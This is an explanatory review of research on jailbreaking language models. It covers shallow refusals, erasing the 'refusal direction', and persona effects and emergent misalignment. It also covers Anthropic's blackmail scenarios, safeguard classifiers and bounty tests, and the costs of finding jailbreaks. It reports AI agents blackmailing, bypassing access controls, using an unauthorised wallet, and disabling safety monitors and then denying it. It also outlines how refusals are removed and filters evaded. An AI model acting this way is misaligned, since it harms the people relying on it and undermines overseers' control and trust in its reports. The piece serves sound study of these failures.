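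So they wrote such examples. They fine-tuned the trained Llama model on 256 harmful requests, and half the time they put up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. They also included ordinary requests so that the model would keep answering those as before. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Kind of attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of the answer supplied | 42.1 | 2.8 |
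| First 40 tokens of the answer supplied | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Computer-generated string added to the request | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Repeated attempts with altered sampling settings | 54.9 | 11.3 |

General quality fell slightly, with the win rate in a standard comparison against an older OpenAI model dropping from 51.8% to 49.5%. So at least part of the shallowness came from a gap in the training examples, and a few hundred unusual examples filled much of it. But the string attack still worked on nearly one request in five, so shallow refusal only partly explained its success.

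Later research has mostly confirmed the pattern and tried to explain it. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that any training on text sends a stronger signal to early tokens, because they influence every prediction that follows. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves, for a simplified version of training, that updates stay concentrated on early tokens and leave later predictions close to the base model's. Shallow refusals may still be avoidable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that presenting training examples in stages roughly tripled the total suppression of unsafe answers in three models. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of ordinary training has usually faded, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0.

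### A direction in the network's activity

A model's word choices show what it does with a request but not how it does it. As a network processes text, its internal activity at any point is a list of thousands of numbers. If there were only two numbers, each request would be a point on graph paper. If harmful requests averaged out at (5, 4) and harmless ones at (2, 0), the arrow from the harmless average to the harmful one would go 3 across and 4 up. Shrunk to a length of one, the arrow would be (0.6, 0.8), which researchers call a direction.

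A request's score, which is its position along the direction, is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second. The harmless average scores 1.2 and the harmful average 6.2. A request at (9, 1) also scores 6.2, because the score doesn't measure differences at right angles to the direction. Researchers can push the model's activity along the direction, or prevent the model from representing any position along it, and see what changes.

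In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found one direction in its internal activations that largely controlled refusal. Erasing this direction stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

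Erasing the direction did little other damage. The largest Llama 3 model scored 79.8 on a broad test of knowledge, down from 79.9. Scores on a test of truthfulness fell consistently, by up to 3.5 points among the largest models. This may be because many of the test's questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

With the direction erased, three of Alibaba's Qwen models gave harmful answers to 78% to 84% of a standard set of forbidden requests. The largest Llama 2 model did so for 62.9% of them, but for only 4.4% when Meta's default safety instructions were in the prompt. Even with the direction erased, that model could still refuse when the prompt told it to be safe.

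The researchers also studied a jailbreak that adds a meaningless string to a request. In a small Qwen model, adding the string to a harmful request suppressed activity along the refusal direction until it was close to the level for a harmless request. They examined only one string on one model, but the result suggests that some prompts have roughly the same effect as the researchers' direct interventions inside the network.

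### One direction or several

Arditi and colleagues called their result an existence proof. They left open what the direction meant and didn't show that it was the only one. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimisation instead of comparing averages, and found several that controlled refusal independently of one another. They also found "cones" of such directions. On graph paper, a cone is the wedge between two arrows, and every arrow inside the wedge also controls refusal.

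More refusal directions don't necessarily make a model safer. Wollschläger and colleagues looked for directions whose removal would make a model comply, so each one they found was another way to disable refusal. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes training models to have several refusal directions, any one of which could enforce refusal if the others failed.

Models also decline for reasons other than safety, for example because a question is incomplete or asks for something they can't do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared the directions for 11 categories of refusal in three models. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Most pairs scored 0.4 to 0.6. The directions are clearly different but far from unrelated,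 since two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would score close to zero.

Yet pushing a model along any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect, making it refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for missing information. Erasing the safety direction removed most safety refusals, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of requests in the non-safety categories. So the original finding explains refusals of harmful requests fairly well, but it doesn't explain everything a model declines to do.

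*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base and trained versions of several small models to see how much of this came from training. The places where the models stored facts had barely moved, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher in the Llama models, and the direction that separates true statements from false ones had also changed little. The refusal direction had changed more. The trained model's direction could make the base model refuse, but the base model's direction had little effect on the trained model.

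These results support part of Yudkowsky's guess that training would leave a model's knowledge in place and add a small check. But the check is less narrow than the word "patch" suggests, because one direction affects refusals across many kinds of harm.

### Recognising harm without declining

In the yoga example, the model may have come to represent yoga as dangerous, or it may merely have started refusing and then written a reason. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that a model represents harm separately from refusal.

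Zhao and colleagues read the network's activity at the last token of the user's request and again at the end of the whole prompt, after some formatting tokens that the software adds. Requests clustered by whether they were harmful at the first point, even when the model went on to wrongly refuse or comply, and by whether the model was about to refuse at the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1.

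Pushing a model along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction could make it refuse a harmless request, so the team needed a test to tell the two apart. They asked models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. For a request about baking a cake, the answer was "No". Pushing along the harmfulness direction changed it to "Certainly", but pushing along the refusal direction did not.

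A reader of Zhao and colleagues' LessWrong post about the paper objected that answering "No" isn't refusing, so the refusal direction might only produce negative words. The team's bomb example also suggests this, since pushing along the refusal direction changed the correct answer, "Certainly", to "No". The researchers replied that the direction may well work in this shallow way, and wondered whether models have any concept of declining beyond producing the words for it.

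Some jailbreaks suppressed the model's refusal signal while its internal activity still marked the request as harmful. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that uses this harmfulness signal directly. On one model, it caught 75% of successful jailbreaks that relied on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for a separate safeguard classifier. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged.

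Two later papers extend the finding. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the internal signal of harm grows stronger as a harmful answer gets longer, even while the model keeps writing it. *HARC* (2026) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in five model families. Training the two to work together made models safer without reducing their general abilities.

In these jailbreaks, then, the model seems to fail less at recognising harm than at acting on that recognition. This counts against Marcus's view that a chatbot only matches the wording of a request to its training data. It is also some evidence for the claim that models know which requests are harmful when they grant them, although a signal researchers can detect inside a model may have little influence on what the model does.

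### Removing refusals from open-weight models

If a few directions control refusal, anyone who can edit a model's parameters can disable refusal. Arditi and colleagues estimated that this cost less than $5 in computing for a 70-billion-parameter model. It still took some expertise in 2024, but by May 2026 a new tool needed "very little effort", according to The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026).

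10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models with their refusals removed, published between January 2024 and early March 2026 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Releases rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after an automated tool appeared in November 2025. Others had made 8,164 compressed copies that run on ordinary computers, so deleting an original no longer removes the model from circulation. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported more than 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024.

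10a Labs also found 1,643 software projects that used or recommended such models. It classified a quarter as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, because a chatbot or security tool without refusals has legitimate uses.

### What follows from a small change

A restraint that someone can remove for $5 may still be real, because a small change can govern a lot of conduct, just as adding the word "not" to a contract can reverse everyone's obligations. Arditi and colleagues note that researchers have also found directions for truth, humour and sentiment, so refusal isn't unusual in having a simple internal representation. The style hypothesis applies to helpfulness too. If a thousand examples are enough to make a model helpful, its helpfulness is as superficial as its refusals, yet hardly anyone concludes that chatbots are only pretending to help.

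Editing a model's parameters is also a different test from talking to it. A drug might make a careful person reckless without showing that the earlier care was fake. Users of a hosted chatbot also cannot access its parameters. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, the extra training made a Llama model much harder to jailbreak, but further training on harmful examples could still undo its refusals. A developer could therefore make refusals reliable in use and still have no way to protect them once the parameters are public.

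A developer can weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it for a harmless task. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the original Llama model to summarise conversations, and the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. The same training barely affected Gemma, whose share rose from 1.8% to 2.0%. When the researchers limited how much training could change the model's predictions for the first few tokens of a response, Llama's share rose only to 3.2%, and it learned to summarise almost as well.

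## Whether a jailbroken model has bad goals

Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to launder money, then explains it while playing a gangster at a user's request. Perhaps the chatbot has no values and has only learned which questions to decline. Perhaps it objects to money laundering, but the user fooled it into treating the answer as harmless fiction. Or perhaps the helpful assistant still objects, and a different character is answering.

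These readings predict different things. A chatbot fooled by the user should refuse again once it learns the truth. One that has switched characters should change in other ways, such as how it describes itself and how it handles the next request. If a chatbot has no values, the moral content of the story shouldn't matter, and a string of nonsense that got past its training would work just as well.

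### Fooled, or somebody else

*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* argues that models never internalized the rule against helping people do serious harm. One commenter replied that a language model can simulate many agents and isn't a single agent itself. On this view, the assistant stays aligned during a role-play jailbreak but is no longer the agent writing the answers. It then makes little sense to ask whether the model as a whole is aligned, because the agents it simulates can differ in alignment, just as people differ in handedness.

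The commenters thought other jailbreaks resembled ordinary cons, in which the user offers a moral excuse for helping and the assistant believes a story that almost no person would. One commenter took this as evidence that models have a moral system, because a moral excuse would not work on a model without one. Another compared the deceived model to the hero of the novel *Ender's Game*, a boy who destroys a planet because he thinks he is playing a simulation.

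Someone objected that a person who lets himself be talked into murder, knowing that it is wrong, is unethical and not merely gullible. Zhao and colleagues' work supports this objection, since in some jailbreaks they still found a signal inside the model that the request was harmful. However, the model might have accepted an excuse for granting the request despite that signal.

The argument from moral excuses also has a weakness, which its defenders mentioned. A good excuse should survive paraphrase, but a carefully tuned jailbreak often becomes much less effective when someone paraphrases it. The forged reasoning that Ye and colleagues tested also lost most of its effect when paraphrased. So some models may respond to moral reasons, but the success of a jailbreak that contains one is poor evidence that the reason made it work.

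### Simulators and Waluigis

The pseudonymous writer janus set out the idea that a chatbot is a cast of characters in *Simulators*, an essay published in September 2022, before ChatGPT was released. A base model learns to continue text that includes the words of saints, salesmen and murderers. janus compared the model to the laws of physics, which govern everything that happens in a scene but have no aims. The characters in the text can have aims, but it would be a mistake to attribute those aims to the model that generates the characters. If this is right, training a base model to be an assistant makes one character much more likely to appear but leaves the others available.

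Cleo Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect*, an essay of March 2023, offered an explanation for why jailbreaks were so easy. Waluigi is the spiteful counterpart of Luigi, a hero of Nintendo's video games. Nardo argued that training a model to play a well-behaved character makes it easier to get the exact opposite, because a detailed description of a hero also specifies most of the matching villain, with only the values reversed. Nardo also argued that in the stories in a model's training data, a character who insists on never breaking a rule often goes on to break it.

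Nardo also argued that the switch tends to go one way, because a villain can pretend to be good but a good character has no reason to do the reverse. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a polite character is a hidden villain who behaves politely nine times out of ten. After ten polite replies, the chance falls only to about 1.8%, but a single cruel reply raises it to 100%. A model that continues the text in the most likely way would then keep writing the character as a villain.

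This was a conjecture supported mainly by examples, and its arithmetic assumes that the good character never slips. But researchers can check some of its claims, including that a model already contains villainous characters and that a model which has turned into one doesn't easily turn back.

### Granting harmful requests and volunteering harm

The best evidence that compliance differs from malice comes from *Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer whose code had security holes that the answer didn't mention. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected. It also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of the time on a selected set of eight. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists some of these answers,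 which included telling users to electrocute themselves, suggesting violence as a way to make quick money and calling for the end of humanity.

Betley and colleagues then tested whether the insecure-code model was simply a jailbroken model. For comparison, they fine-tuned a second model to accept harmful requests. They gave both models harmless open-ended questions, a standard set of forbidden requests, factual questions that test truthfulness, and text adventures in which a player can gain by acting unethically. According to *"Emergent misalignment" vs "Jailbroken models"*, the insecure-code model was more unsafe overall but also more likely to refuse a harmful request.

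The jailbroken model granted more harmful requests than the insecure-code model but volunteered less harm. It had learned to do what users asked, so it was unlikely to produce anything harmful unless they asked for it. The insecure-code model refused many harmful requests but gave dangerous advice to users with harmless ones. A test that counted only refusals would have wrongly ranked the jailbroken model as the more malicious of the two.

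In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested a purer example of a compliant model, a version of GPT-4o that nobody had trained to refuse. They gave it 44 prompts that might draw out malicious answers. It scored 7% for misalignment because of a few narrow faults, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but it showed no general malice. Fine-tuning on bad advice about subjects like health or car repair made both this model and the ordinary GPT-4o broadly misaligned, to a similar degree, so refusal training neither caused the problem nor protected against it in this experiment.

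The two conditions do overlap in their personas, though. Wang and colleagues used a tool that splits a network's internal activity into many separate features, and looked for those that had become more active in the misaligned models. The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the ordinary GPT-4o produced malicious answers in the style of a cartoon villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. The feature was also strongly active on role-play jailbreaks. DAN, the jailbreak persona of 2022, appeared in the written reasoning of a few reasoning models that the team had rewarded for bad advice.

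Wang and colleagues suggest that a base model learns many characters from its training text, some of them immoral. On their account, training on bad advice strengthens the immoral characters because they are more likely to give such advice, and the model takes on their other behavior too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar pattern in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning strengthened features connected with jailbreak personas and deception, and weakened those connected with being an assistant. When the team searched a million web documents for the source of the harmful features, it repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

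These results support Nardo's guess that the villains are already in the model. They also mean that the kind of jailbreak matters. Training a model to accept every request produces an obliging assistant, but asking it to play a ruthless criminal may call up a character who would be harmful in other ways as well. That character lasts for only one conversation, whereas the training in the insecure-code experiment made a bad character appear for users who hadn't asked for one.

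It is unclear how much this shows about the model's "goals". Betley and colleagues saw no such effect when the training prompts gave a legitimate reason for requesting insecure code, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes as an educational framing. The code was just as insecure, so what the model learned seems to have depended on the intent that the examples implied. The model appears to have inferred what sort of character to play. That character can also disappear quickly. Wang and colleagues found that 120 examples of secure code reduced an insecure-code model's misalignment to 0.1%.

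Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, doubt that the recovery is as easy as it looks. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model alternately on risky and sensible financial advice. At first, 40 sensible examples seemed enough to undo the misalignment, but the sensible answers were much longer than the risky ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared when the team matched the lengths. They also confirmed that the misaligned model differed from a jailbroken one, since it gave harmful answers to harmless questions but its answers to harmful questions hardly changed.

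Nobody has settled what causes the effect. Domingues and colleagues list explanations based on personas, on the intent behind the data and on the training process, and say that researchers have supported each with different models and data, so the results don't show which is right. Measured rates also depend on the choice of questions, judge and threshold. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* offers a less alarming explanation in its title. But a model that had only lost its filter should have accepted harmful requests about as readily as the jailbroken one, and Betley and colleagues' model did not.

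### Locating the assistant

If a jailbreak replaces the assistant with another character, the replacement should be visible inside the network. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for it in three open-weight chat models with 27 billion to 70 billion parameters. They instructed each model to play 275 characters, including a consultant, a pirate and a ghost, and asked every character the same 240 questions. They then averaged the model's internal activity over each character's answers, which gave one point per character.

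They then found the line along which these points were most spread out. In all three models, it ran from theatrical or fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to sober ones, such as reviewers and consultants. The model's default, when it answered without a role, lay almost at the sober end. Lu and colleagues defined the assistant axis as the arrow from the average of all the characters to this default, and this arrow pointed almost along the line.

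The axis seems to exist before anyone trains the assistant. When the team pushed two base models along it and had them complete a sentence about their job, the models wrote more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. So the assistant appears to be a blend of human characters from the training text, to which later training adds details like being an AI.

To see what moves a model away from its default assistant persona, the researchers had other AI systems play users in long conversations. The models stayed close to that persona when asked for code or help with writing, but drifted from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. They drifted most after messages that disclosed emotional distress, demanded that the model describe its own experience, or asked for writing in a particular voice. No one was attempting a jailbreak,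 but in one conversation a model encouraged a user's delusions about having discovered a new kind of mind, and in another a model endorsed a simulated user's wish to leave the world behind.

Lu and colleagues tested deliberate persona jailbreaks using 1,100 combinations of a persona and a harmful question. The models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of question without the persona. Pushing the models towards the assistant end of the axis reduced the harm, usually because the model went along with the conversation but gave harmless advice. For example, an extremist character now proposed a boycott.

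The team also devised a gentler intervention, called activation capping, which acts only when a model strays. It measures the model's position along the axis and, if this falls below a chosen minimum, adds just enough to bring it back:

new activity = old activity − v × min(position − minimum, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to a length of one. If the minimum is 4 and the model's position is 1, the last term is −3, so the formula adds 3 units along the axis. If the position is 6, the last term is zero and nothing changes. The team tested capping on two models and found that it cut harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence. With a reduction of that size, a jailbreak that had worked 80% of the time would still work about a third of the time.

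Some of these findings fit the persona reading well. If jailbroken models had simply misjudged a request, it is hard to see why moving them towards a character would help so much. But a model that leaves the assistant's region doesn't necessarily turn bad. The researchers had one model play a role, then asked it an unrelated harmful question. Its distance from the assistant in the first answer correlated with harmful answers to the second at only 0.39 to 0.52, accounting for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The model was about equally far from the assistant when playing angels and demons, but it gave more harmful answers as demons.

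The models could also switch back. A model's position depended mostly on the user's latest message and much less on its previous position. In one case, Lu and colleagues cast a model as a dealer in inside information, and it answered one unethical question after another. They then asked it for ordinary explanations, such as how an amateur investor should do research, and it moved back to the assistant's region. When they next asked for something illegal, it refused in half of the repeated trials. This counts against Nardo's claim that a villain tends to stay once it has appeared.

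The three models were mid-sized and ran without written reasoning, so the strongest current systems might keep their default personality better or worse. Lu and colleagues also acknowledge that a single straight line is a crude picture of a personality.

### Harm that no user asked for

In all these jailbreaks a person supplied the harmful aim, which is why some writers count them as a form of user control. Giving a model an innocent task is a better way to learn what it would do on its own. In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* experiments put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at invented companies. In the best-known scenario, the model found messages showing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Models from every developer sometimes resorted to blackmail or another betrayal of the company without being told to.

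Anthropic had designed these scenarios to leave the models few decent options, and said it knew of no such case in real use. The models may also have noticed that the scenarios were artificial. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed much more often when it treated the situation as real in its written reasoning than when it treated it as a test. This result could be reassuring, because the model may have been acting out a fictional story, or disturbing, because it behaved worse when it thought the stakes were real.

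By late 2026 there were cases from actual work. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had published 19 incidents in which its agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, did things their developers hadn't authorised. One agent got past the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. The question of whether this was ethical appears several times in its written reasoning, but it carried on. Another agent, during a test, found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it and used the money to finish its task. The question of permission also appears in its reasoning, and the agent settled it by calling the funds "effectively abandoned".

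ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two more cases from October. An agent repairing software switched off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team because someone had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched a chat history. Another agent, while moving a program to match an existing example, removed the program's safety monitor and then told the user that it had not.

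These incidents bear more directly on goals than a jailbreak does, because the harmful step came from the system. They are also harder to excuse as the result of deception. No user had made up a sympathetic story about the hospital data, and the agent had stated the objection in its own reasoning. It is also hard to describe a false statement about removing a monitor as obedience to anyone.

Yet the agents were mostly pursuing goals that people had given them. They were trying to answer a research question, complete a test or repair some code, and they ignored limits on how to do it. This is misalignment by the usual definition, but it is some way from a system pursuing goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field whom Forlini quotes, offered an explanation for an earlier incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. If an automatic grader fails to detect a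 model's cheating, it rewards the cheating, and the model becomes more likely to cheat again.

OpenAI suggested that the October cases might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), the company hadn't determined whether the agents were overzealous in following instructions or had some tendency to evade monitoring. Clearer instructions should improve the first kind of agent, but the second might use any ambiguity it found to avoid oversight.

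The number 19 is also hard to interpret. OpenAI chose what to publish, it discovered some incidents months late, and readers don't know how many millions of tasks went well. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) points out that longer tasks give a fault more chances to appear. The company paused internal access to one long-running model after seeing failures that earlier tests had missed. A rise in incidents may therefore reflect longer tasks rather than worse inclinations.

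### An honest cashier who is easily replaced

Readers of the 2026 post proposed the persona reading. Its author didn't reject it, but replied that what matters is whether the language model as a whole is safe. An honest default persona offers little assurance if any user can ask for a dishonest one and get it.

The post's author said the optimists' position requires that it be easy to train a good persona and easy to make that persona so dominant that realistic attacks can't displace it. The author regarded jailbreaks as strong evidence against the second claim and weak evidence against the first, since some jailbreaks work without any change of character. The commenter who had defended the assistant's good character agreed about the second claim and added that long emotional conversations can also displace the persona, but cited Lu and colleagues' work as a sign of progress.

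That agreement narrows the dispute considerably. Whether a model has bad values, or good ones that a stranger can switch off, makes no difference to someone deciding whether to put it in charge of a power station, but it does matter to whoever has to fix the model. If the assistant character is sound but easy to dislodge, developers should work on making it more stable, but if the character itself is careless about limits, making it more stable will preserve the carelessness.

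OpenAI's incidents suggest that the second possibility deserves attention. In Lu and colleagues' conversations, coding kept models closest to the assistant, and OpenAI's agents turned off their monitors during routine coding jobs. The models were different, and nobody has published measurements of what was happening inside OpenAI's. But the reports contain no sign that another character had taken over, so as far as anyone outside the company can tell, the assistant turned off the monitors.

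## Whether refusals have become harder to break since 2023

Three writers made claims in 2022 and 2023 that later tests can check. Mowshowitz, in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*, saw "full futility" in training a chatbot to withhold what it can do. Alexander guessed that chatbots would be about as secure as ordinary software within months or years. Quintin Pope claimed that every OpenAI assistant up to GPT-4 had been more robust than the one before, and saw no strong reason to expect the trend to reverse.

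These claims are hard to check because most tests measure a developer's whole defence, and since 2025 the strongest defences have included much more than the chatbot's own refusals.

### A filter on each side of the chatbot

The best-documented addition is the safeguard classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds one to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

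The developers begin with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of content to allow and block. For chemical weapons, the allowed list includes school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, while the blocked list includes obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model not trained to refuse then writes questions and answers of both kinds. Software translates and paraphrases these and applies known jailbreak techniques to disguise them, so that the same content appears in many forms.

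Anthropic then fine-tunes two language models on these labelled examples. One checks the user's message. The other estimates, after each token the chatbot writes, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the answer stops there.

This design addresses both weaknesses that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt identified in 2023. The disguised examples cover many odd formats that ordinary refusal training leaves out, and the filter has no competing objective because it doesn't also have to be helpful.

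Anthropic tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined as one method that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (the true figure could be from about 3,200 to 7,400). None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, but nine contained answers that detailed to more than six.

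The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product. A filter that blocks so much is bound to stop many attacks too. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a second version with a longer list of allowed content and tested it on prepared attacks, including kinds left out of its training. Attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and under 5% of the time with them. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points, and running costs rose by 23.7%.

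Unlike prepared attacks, people adapt to the filter. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model through eight levels of forbidden questions. The Decoder (2025) reported that someone passed all eight after participants had sent about 300,000 messages and spent about 3,700 hours. A web summary, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, says that four people passed in the end, one of them with a true universal jailbreak.

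### The second generation

Anthropic kept attacking its own design, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described how it failed. Some attackers split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces. Others got the chatbot to disguise its answer so that a filter that checked the answer without the question wouldn't flag it.

Two of these attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3% respectively, so an attacker who got past the filter would have been using a much less capable assistant. Cunningham and colleagues were not very reassured by this, because the gap between the two scores suggests that somebody could find an attack that weakens the model less.

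Their main remedy was to check each answer together with the question that prompted it. To save money, they then added a linear probe to screen exchanges first. The probe scores the chatbot's internal activity along a learned direction, which takes almost no extra computation because the chatbot has to compute that activity anyway. When the probe's score is high, as it was for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate classifier also examines the exchange, and the system weights the two scores nearly equally.

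The table compares four designs. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, and as a universal jailbreak if it got them for all eight.

| Design | Attempts by testers | Serious weaknesses | Universal jailbreaks | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer checked separately | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
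| Question and answer checked together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The zero in the third row covers only the paid contest. Outside the contest, experts did find universal jailbreaks for that design, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the last design and identified one serious weakness, which took 30 hours to find.

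The last design looks the safest, but the numbers are small. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have uncovered 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The evidence of improvement over the second and third designs is weaker still, and Anthropic changed the questions and the rewards between some of the tests. The reduction in computing power is much clearer, as the last design needs only 3.5% as much as the first.

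A refusal rate of 0.05% means that the system blocks one ordinary request in 2,000. These refusals may fall heavily on a few people, since biologists send the requests most likely to resemble dangerous biology. Constantin (July 2026) reported in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that Claude had blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

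### How long an expert needs

Anthropic ran those tests on its own product, but outsiders have also found large gains, though not everywhere. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested advanced models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The government's announcement of the findings, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that the time the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours.

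In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by one of the institute's researchers, Davies (2025) gave the two times as ten minutes and seven hours, for models about six months apart. The experts still got through every system they tried. Their times varied widely between companies, with some companies' latest models taking about 30 minutes and others' about five hours. The kind of request mattered even more. Getting help with biological misuse took five hours, while getting other harmful content took ten minutes. A company can therefore publish impressive results for a new model that users can still get to produce abusive content.

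Seven hours of an expert's work isn't much if anyone can copy the resulting prompt. In 2023, shared jailbreaks circulated for months. A company that runs its own model can now watch for a known attack and block it, so an attacker may have to repeat that work and may lose an account each time.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the Berkeley research nonprofit FAR.AI measured how hard refusals are to break by estimating what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into their components and had software recombine them into several hundred thousand prompts, and its estimate assumes the attacker uses that software.

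Finding a universal jailbreak for xAI's Grok 4.5 cost $58, or $24 for hacking alone. Finding one for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The software found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. These costs are for an attacker who combines existing techniques without learning from the results. On some models, an expert who refined the attacks found about ten times as many that worked.

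Two days before FAR.AI published its results, Constantin reported that researchers at the technology company Cisco had got information about biological weapons out of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation, with success rates of up to 88%. Both findings could be right, because a tester can get a chatbot to answer one request without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most requests. Someone who needs only one answer doesn't need such a method, though. The results also depend heavily on how detailed and dangerous an answer must be to count as a success.

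### Models that anyone can download

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a filter and can also edit the model itself to remove its refusals. Davies reported that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, refused every harmful request made plainly but complied with 98% to 100% of them under attack. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, complied with 0.3% of plain harmful requests and up to 99.4% under attack.

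GPT-4 showed the same pattern in 2023. These newer models refuse plain requests more reliably than GPT-4 did, so a buyer who tried only plain requests would think the problem was solved. The developers also cannot fix the copies that people have already downloaded.

Moonshot did take a different precaution with Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing material about hacking from the model's training while keeping general programming, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). This is a sensible response to Mowshowitz's argument, because nobody can extract an ability the model never acquired.

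NIST, the US standards agency, published an evaluation of the previous model, Kimi K3, that suggests why a lack of ability can matter more than a refusal. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks. But in a simulated attack on a company's network, it got to step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models got to step 28.5. It is difficult to leave hacking ability out of a model, because a model good at repairing software needs to understand how software breaks.

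### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

That overlap was central to the June 2026 dispute in which the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Anthropic switched the model off for everybody. The order also covered a related model, Mythos 5, and applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Willison, whose program was querying Fable once a minute, lost access at 9:59 pm Washington time on 12 June, less than five hours after the order arrived.

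The government relied on a partner's report of a jailbreak. According to Anthropic's statement, which Willison quotes, the order gave no details of the security concern, and officials had offered only spoken evidence. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration of the technique. The demonstration turned up a few minor flaws that were already public, and the company said other available models could find them without a jailbreak.

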